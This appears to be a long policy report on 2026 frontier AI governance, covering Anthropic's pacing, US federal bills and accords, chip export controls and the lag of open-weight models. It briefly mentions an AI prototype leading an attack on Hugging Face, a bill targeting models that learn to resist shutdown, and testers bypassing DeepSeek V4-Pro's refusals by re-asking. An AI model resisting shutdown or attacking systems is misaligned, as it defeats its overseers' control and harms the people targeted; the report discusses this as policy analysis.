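Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic has no such power. Karpf also expects that evaluators paid a fraction of what the staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

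METR's record so far is better than this suggests. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and disclosed how much the company redacted. But it can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic can end their voluntary arrangement. Karpf is right that evaluators can expose a broken promise only while the company gives them access.

Amodei's answer is a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A leading company can exert more of this pressure, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

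In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's rivals not only copy some of its safety practices but also race to keep up with its models. If those practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them isn't worth the added competition. Amodei also concedes that a company can influence its rivals from behind, though less strongly, so the argument doesn't require Anthropic to lead.

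Anthropic's rivals have copied it, mostly where copying required little sacrifice. Eleven companies adopted safety frameworks, and Altman promised to match its evaluators within hours. A practice that sets a company back by months is a much harder test of whether competitors will follow, and the six-week delay is the first real chance to find out.

Karpf's objection applies mainly to who writes the rules. A company that designs the limits for its whole industry can choose ones that protect its lead, whereas a leader that slows down first gives up some of its lead. The leading company is also best placed to slow down, since it can lose a few weeks and still be level with its rivals. Amodei's November proposals for legislation would leave the decision to Congress, but Karpf's suspicion would still apply if legislators required everyone to do only what Anthropic already does.

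## United States federal plans: review before release or permission to train

During 2026 the White House, several members of Congress, Anthropic and OpenAI put forward federal plans for frontier AI. Most would apply shortly before a model's release. Only two, a bill from progressive Democrats and Amodei's November proposals, would let the government stop or delay training. By early December Congress had passed none of the plans. Two were in effect, an executive order and an accord with six companies, but both were voluntary.

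| Plan | Stage | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Release | Strong hacking ability in classified tests | Developer, which may offer the government early access | None | In force, voluntary |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release | The most capable models | Developer, after a government evaluation | No figures given | Proposal |
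| Warner's July bill | Release | Ability at tasks that pose a serious risk | Developer, after 21 days of government access | At least $100,000 a day | Pending; an objection blocked a later bill for 45 days of access |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Release | An "advanced" system | Developer, once it has met its duties to a federal evaluation programme | At least $1 million a day | Pending |
| Anthropic's June framework | Release | More than 10^25 FLOP, at a large developer | Government, after an outside assessment | Fines linked to global revenue | Proposal |
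| Senate negotiators' draft | Release | The most advanced capabilities | Government, subject to a court challenge | Not public | Talks stalled in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training and release | "Advanced" AI, as a new department defines it | The new department | Up to 20 years in prison; closure of the company | Pending |
| Amodei's November proposals | Training, internal use and release | Developers at or near the frontier | Government or licensed testers | Blocked training or release | Proposal |
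| White House Accord | Whole company | Signing | Each company, with an auditor it hires | None | First deadlines on December 31 |

### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, directs officials to set up classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests measure only hacking, so a model that is dangerous because it could help someone design a biological virus would not qualify.

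A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Those partners use the model to secure critical infrastructure before its general release, which could therefore come well after the 30 days.

Industry had pushed for a shorter period. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some company officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

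The order also states that this part of it does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. This did not prevent the Commerce Department from ordering Anthropic ten days later to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5, because the department relied on export-control law.

### Compulsory access without a veto

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed in July to make early access compulsory. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises the bill, which would require developers to register each frontier model and give the NSA its weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Developers who failed to do so would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

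The NSA couldn't block a release, however. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the agency would share guidance on any threats it found, and the company could decide whether to follow it. A developer could therefore learn on day 20 that its model was dangerous and still release it on day 22. The main benefit would be giving the government three weeks to warn hospitals, banks and power companies. The main drawback is that thieves would have another copy of the weights to target.

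Warner also sought 45 days of access before release, but a Republican objection blocked his bill in the Senate. He intends to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

OpenAI's proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), has the same date as the executive order and goes further. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but couldn't approve or block the model. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

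Congress would set a deadline for these evaluations. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from delays at CAISI, but it would also let a government end the reviews by underfunding the office.

OpenAI's plan applies to more than release in one respect. Independent assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine how a developer uses its models internally and its progress towards recursive self-improvement. But developers would have to report serious incidents only for "deployed models". Read literally, that wording would exclude the unreleased prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face a month later.

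Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would bar a developer from deploying an advanced system unless the developer has met its duties to the programme, including giving it detailed information about training. In September 2026 the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

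### Power to block a release

Anthropic's June plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse.

It would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development spending. Because of the spending test, it would still cover a developer that stopped selling AI, while California's SB 53 might not.

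*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's essay accompanying the plan, compares frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they can carry passengers. The government could also reverse a release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private testers would be quicker to set up, but if developers could choose among them, a lenient tester might win the most business, which the inspections would have to prevent.

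In June, Amodei thought this was enough for the time being. He added that stricter rules might become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Less than six months later he was asking for limits on training.

Meanwhile, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were drafting a bill with a similar power to block releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on people close to the talks. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court.

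Cruz had spoken in 2025 against burdening AI developers with European-style rules, so his part in these talks shows how far some Republicans had moved. But the senators disagreed about who should run the tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

On September 11, Gold still considered the bill the most likely route to a law that year (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

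The House's main bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require less. Large developers would undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that, under the draft the bill developed from, a developer could publish its report on the same day it released the model. A report published that day would inform the public but give officials no time to act before the release.

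### Permission to train

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. After that, a developer would need government approval both to build an advanced model and to deploy it.

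*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the new department's secretary would define "advanced" AI and could move the threshold as the technology improved. A company that wanted a permit would have to give the secretary complete access to its digital and physical infrastructure, including its data centres.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar add that the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage. If a model learned to resist shutdown or carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, the department would supervise the removal of those abilities. It would also oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

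The penalties are far harsher than in any other plan. A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves it. Wilkins also reports that employees could lose the right to work in the industry for 10 years.

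The bill defines superintelligence broadly, to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models already do better than most people at programming, mathematics and many exams. A prosecutor could argue that some of them meet this definition, and a company couldn't easily be sure that its next model would not. If the definition named particular tasks and scores, the bill would be less likely to ban products already on sale.

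The plan's effect would also depend on who ran the department. The sponsors' summary gives no deadline for ending the pause, so a secretary reluctant to end it could prolong it by writing the rules slowly. But a president who opposed regulation could appoint a secretary who wrote weak rules in a few weeks and defined "advanced" so narrowly that no company needed a permit.

Some people who build these systems support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

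Sanders also argues that the bill would hold companies to their own promises. His office points out that Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. These promises are a good answer to anyone who calls a pause unthinkable, but they don't justify the bill's timing, because the companies promised to stop only after reaching that point and the bill would stop them immediately.

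### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

In his November essay, Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

His proposals would nevertheless give the government considerable power over development. As summarised in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), they would require a frontier developer to assess the risks each time it started training a model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. The law would also set capability thresholds, and a model that reached one without matching gains in safety and security could not go ahead. Developers would have to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has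 already done voluntarily.

The most original proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before researchers could use a significantly more capable model to help improve the next one. They could keep working in the meantime, but only with an older model.

Suppose a company would need 180 days to develop its next model with the help of its old model, or 120 days with its new one, which would make the research 1.5 times as fast. If the company has to wait 90 days before using the new model, it does half the work in those 90 days and the other half in the next 60, finishing in 150 days. The 90-day wait therefore delays the next model by 30 days.

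More generally, if the new model makes research k times as fast, a wait of w days delays its successor by w × (1 − 1/k) days, as long as the wait ends before the successor is finished. In the example, a 60-day wait would delay the successor by 20 days. If the new model made research four times as fast, the 90-day wait would delay it by about 68 days. The same rule therefore slows developers more as AI gets better at AI research, and slows them only a little if AI turns out to help less than Amodei fears.

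Anthropic can use the new model for safety and security work from the first day of its own 14-day wait. At a speed-up of 1.5, that wait delays the next model by less than five days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the offer is so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping.

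Häggström is right that 14 days is very short. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from some critical level of ability, which he considers optimistic, waits of 14 days can add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days could add at most 360 to 540 days, which is much closer to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. So Häggström's objection applies more strongly to what Anthropic has done than to what Amodei wants Congress to do.

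A company could also get around the waiting period by splitting a large improvement across many models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a researcher had asked the new model or the old one for advice, so the rule would depend on the evaluators inside each company.

Unless the law also covered rivals' use, a developer that sold its new model immediately could see rivals use it for research while its own staff waited. This would give companies a reason to keep the model off the market until the wait was over, so a limit on development would delay sales as well.

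Anthropic has combined the two kinds of limit. It delayed its next training run by six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord has little to do with the far more capable systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

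The accord concerns how a company supervises itself. It doesn't require any model to pass a test, and it sets no limit on training or sale. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the original text had no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

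By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

A company that misses these dates breaks no law and pays no fine. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on December 31 and still have no results to show the public months later.

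The government can pressure companies that signed the accord, since it buys AI from them and showed in June that it could take a model off the market within hours. But those powers come from other laws, and officials could use them just as easily against a company that had kept every promise. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Until it does, the deadlines mainly help journalists and investors notice which companies are late.

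### Do the plans favour the companies that wrote them?

Critics such as David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, describe the industry's proposals as regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI want to make outside evaluation compulsory. Both already have staff who deal with evaluators, while a newer company would have to hire people for this work.

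The main reply is that the requirements wouldn't cover newer companies. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt nearly every startup, and OpenAI says it wants to avoid "locking today's industry structure into law". A company that grew past the thresholds would face new costs, but by then it would have hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue or a research budget of more than a billion.

The charge fits some proposals better than others. OpenAI's proposal would leave every decision about release to the developer, which serves OpenAI's interests. A waiting period would most disadvantage the company whose models help most with AI research, which may well be Anthropic. Investors seemed unworried, since Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei's announcement, but they were reacting to a 14-day wait, not a law.

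The ban bill is hard to describe as capture at all, since it would stop the leading companies' main business.

### How much time each plan would give China

The fear of losing to China is a weaker argument against review before release than against requiring permission to train. A review delays sales, but the developer can keep training during it. The developer can also submit a model while finishing its own tests, so Warner's 21-day review might add almost nothing to the schedule. Even the 45-day version would not interrupt the company's research.

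Amodei's waiting period would slow research by only weeks for each model, but several such delays could use up much of a lead over China that he puts at 6 to 12 months at most. He therefore also wants tighter export controls on China.

The objection is strongest against an open-ended pause. If the new department took a year to write its rules, American developers could lose their whole lead before it issued the first permit. Sanders and Casar answer that the United States should pursue a worldwide ban through treaties, alliances and export controls. But their bill would start the American pause without waiting for China to agree.

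### Where to draw the line

A rule needs to identify dangerous models without covering everything else, and each plan does this differently. Training compute is the clearest test because a company can calculate it before training starts, but it misses small models with strong abilities, such as OpenAI's o1-mini in 2024.

Warner's bill is meant to avoid that gap by covering any model that performs very well, or "could be modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Senator Warner's office, 2026). This would cover a small but dangerous model. It might also cover many harmless ones, since people can retrain almost any open-weight model for a new purpose, and a company couldn't know what every customer might do.

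The executive order's classified tests are harder to cheat on because developers don't know the questions. That also means a developer can't work out alone whether its model will qualify, so the order lets developers ask. This works for a voluntary scheme with a few companies, but a court would probably want clearer notice before upholding a fine.

Amodei's waiting period needs a measure of progress rather than danger. Parekh writes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, which ordinarily measures how well a model predicts text. Evaluators could calculate this metric the same way for every company. But post-training can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text, so the metric might miss a large advance.

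*The Frontier Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, excludes from harmful information anything the public can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore excuse an answer by showing that it was already in a library book, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. This limit is useful because companies could otherwise use each other's models as an excuse.

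### Fines too small, sentences too harsh

The fines in the bills look small beside the companies' income. Anthropic earned about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal's minimum fine of $1 million a day is about half a percent of that, and Warner's minimum is a tenth as much as theirs. A company with a very profitable model might choose to pay the fine. Judges could impose more than the minimum, but this would deter a company only if it expected them to.

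Anthropic's proposal to link fines to global revenue, and to raise them for repeated violations, would make it harder for companies to treat penalties as a small business expense. So would a power to block the release itself, because the company would lose the product.

The ban bill has the opposite problem, because prosecutors might hesitate to ask for 20 years in prison, or for the end of a company with thousands of employees, over a dispute about what counts as "advanced". Its inspectors may matter more than its penalties, because a developer that expects to be caught will usually comply even if the penalty is moderate. The department would need enough inspectors with the skills to understand what they saw in the data centres, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it inspected.

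### What the midterms changed

When Democrats take control of the House in January, they will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes there. Wilkins reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI to top the party's agenda from day one. Ted Lieu, one of the party's leaders in the House, criticised Republicans for letting the industry "run wild".

The ban bill's prospects have improved but are still poor. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support it, and any bill the current Congress doesn't pass will expire in early January and have to be reintroduced. Trump can also veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Cappelletti noted in September that Trump was resisting calls for more oversight, even from the heads of the leading AI companies.

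The election may help the plans for review before release more than the plans for permission to train. Some Republicans had already been negotiating over a power to block dangerous models, and Democrats are now in a stronger position to ask for government testing. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which also fits what many Democrats want.

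## Chip export controls and how quickly rivals catch up

Amodei wants tighter controls on chips sold to China because his proposed waiting period would use up part of the American lead. Such controls combine a limit on sales with a limit on development. The US government restricts which customers Nvidia may serve, with the aim of slowing the training of AI models in China. It can stop some of the chips from reaching Chinese data centres, although it has no authority to inspect those data centres or stop a training run.

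Most lawmakers who back the controls want to beat China, not to slow AI down in general. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Representative Keith Self warns that chips that train frontier models can also power military targeting, surveillance and cyberattacks. The controls reduce the danger from AI itself only if they hold back a careless developer or give American developers room to slow down. Competition makes the controls easier to adopt, because American AI companies lose nothing when a foreign rival gets fewer chips, though the companies that sell the chips lose revenue.

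### Which firms can stop a shipment

A few other firms are nearly as hard to replace as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch machine maker ASML. A leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to avoid leaving the chip idle, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. The machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip come mainly from three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

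The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to foreign firms by requiring a licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC uses American machines, so it needs a licence to make advanced AI chips for some Chinese designers. To restrict chipmaking equipment, the United States also relies on the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies want to keep their Chinese customers.

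A ban on exporting finished chips to China can take effect within months, but it encourages China to make its own. Banning exports of chipmaking machines makes that harder, though the full effect takes years.

### Four years of tightening and loosening

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export a chip to China if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same computing speed as the restricted versions. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. Commerce extended the controls to both chips in October 2023, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has much less computing power but enough memory to answer users' questions efficiently. In December 2024 Commerce added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment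 to the controls.

The second Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20. It relented in July, and in August it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The Commerce Department's default had been to refuse licences for the H200, but in January 2026 it began reviewing each application on its merits, according to Lawfare. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

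Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the three months to October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. A company that ran all of them for 90 days at 40 percent of top speed could do about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training, several times the estimated total for OpenAI's GPT-5. In practice, several buyers share such chips and use many of them to serve customers. Even so, a few months of looser rules can matter a great deal.

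On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China but didn't explain why. The United States had issued new export rules the day before, and Begeek's *Nvidia met fin à ses ventes de puces H200 en Chine* (2026) reports that Beijing was already accepting fewer deliveries. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips remained off limits.

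Smugglers have supplied China with some of the AI chips that were not licensed for export. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned AI chips reached China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, on the day Trump said he would allow H200 sales, the Justice Department announced a case involving a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s.

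In a more recent case, a federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped divert AI technology to China, which the company denies (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

### The chip measures in the defence bill

Congress is now close to writing stricter controls into law. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe the text of the annual defence bill that a senior House Republican released on December 8. It includes three measures on chips:

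- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Before licensing weaker AI chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the sales wouldn't reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which describes the Senate version.
- The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips, to make smuggling easier to detect.
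- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China more kinds of chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said lawmakers had softened it, but that it would still cover several advanced tools China can buy today.

McGuire said the legislation would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. A Chinese developer that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in a data centre abroad.

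A year earlier, Nvidia had defeated a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, with the White House's support. The act would have required chip sellers to fill American orders first, according to MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*. Support for the new measures grew after lawmakers learned of an alleged affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the controls within days, but the House had not yet voted when the article was published.

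### Are Chinese developers short of chips?

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. These are some of its figures:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
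| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored nearly as well, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. That puts it below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk.

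A small training run doesn't prove that a company is short of chips. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, with similarly little compute, although it could buy as many chips as it could afford. Developers who publish their models often keep them small so that others can run them cheaply.

Chinese developers' own statements are better evidence of a shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower knowledge partly to having less training compute than leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. A chip shortage can therefore slow research even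 at a company with plenty of customers. These developers have some reason to blame American policy for their weaknesses, but companies are usually reluctant to tell customers that their products are behind.

China's own factories replace only some of the chips that export controls block. Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and the figure is now old. Even so, it suggests that smuggling and licensed sales can add as much to China's supply as a year of Huawei's production, especially since Nvidia's chips are generally better.

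### Buying time or building a competitor

Supporters argue that the controls slow rivals down. A Chinese laboratory can't train this year with chips that a factory will make in 2029, and limits on chipmaking equipment may push that date back further.

David Sacks argued the opposite when he was at the White House. As Lawfare summarises it, he thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, because strict controls take revenue from American companies and help Huawei and its competitor Cambricon win customers. Huang said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", though Nvidia would profit from selling there.

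Sacks assumes that China would stay dependent on American chips if it could buy them. If Begeek is right that Beijing was accepting fewer H200s while Washington was still licensing them, the Chinese government wants its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips. American controls would then affect how quickly China builds that industry more than whether it does.

Export controls can still speed up China's development of its own chips. Huawei gains customers who might have preferred Nvidia, along with the money and experience to improve its chips. Supporters and critics of the controls may both be right, since the controls may reduce China's computing power now but increase its ability to make chips later. The repeated changes in American policy may have been worse than consistently restricting sales or consistently allowing them, because they let large numbers of chips through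 and showed Chinese buyers that the supply could stop at any time.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

How long the controls can delay rivals depends on how far behind those rivals are. Epoch AI measured the lag of open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. For example, if the best open model on May 1 matched the closed leader of January 1 but no later leader, the lag on May 1 would be four months.

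Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these samples. On this generous test, the average lag was four months. When the open model's main score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag was six months.

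The average difference in scores was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months and an average score difference of 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

The gap between the two countries looked similar in April. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later.

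Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. American companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The gap in hacking ability matters most for the restrictions on Mythos and Fable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, which require long chains of steps, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

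In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. By then the leading open model was GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their results don't show that the gap widened again over the summer.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a third estimate, from Lyptus Research, that open models trail the best closed models by about 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. On those figures, open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

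### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours. Z.ai could delete its own copy of GLM-5.3, but everyone who had downloaded the model could keep running it and sharing it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses most of its safeguards. It can't monitor conversations, ban a user or add a classifier to copies on other people's computers. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before publication, but AISI notes that users can often undo this easily. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

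A limit on the sale of a closed model therefore protects the public only until someone publishes a similar one. If a lag of six to seven months had held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open equivalent would have appeared in October or November. AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. But GLM-5.3 already poses a meaningful risk. Epoch's researchers used it to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes.

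American rules on release don't address this well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews had not covered open-weight models as of August. A mandatory review could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but Z.ai could still publish its own from China.

Chip restrictions still have some effect after a model is published, because a criminal or a government needs hardware to run many copies of a large model. This effect fades as models become more efficient. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

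Open weights also help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July when it used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents. AISI suggests that defenders use the lag to prepare, by fixing flaws with the best closed models before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

### If one country slows down alone

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China keeps developing AI at its usual pace. If American developers stop, they lose the whole lead in six months. If they work at half speed, the lead lasts a year, and at three-quarters speed it lasts two years. In each case they gain six months of delay in total, spread over a longer period when they slow down less.

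Amodei's plan to gain an extra year or two is difficult because the United States leads China by only four to six months. It couldn't delay that long without falling behind unless China also slowed down. An agreement could achieve that, and in principle chip controls could too. If the controls held China to 80 percent of its usual pace, American developers could also work at 80 percent and keep their lead.

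The lead may last longer than this calculation suggests. Chinese developers learn from American research and American models' answers, so they would probably slow down too if American developers stopped producing anything new. The estimates behind Gan's 12-month cap on delay also assume that a rival would need longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests.

### Do limits on computing power lose their force?

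Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. If so, export controls would matter less over time. Their argument uses "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and a standard formula for how it falls as effective training compute C increases:

Loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

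The second term shrinks as C grows, so each further tenfold increase in compute helps less than the one before.

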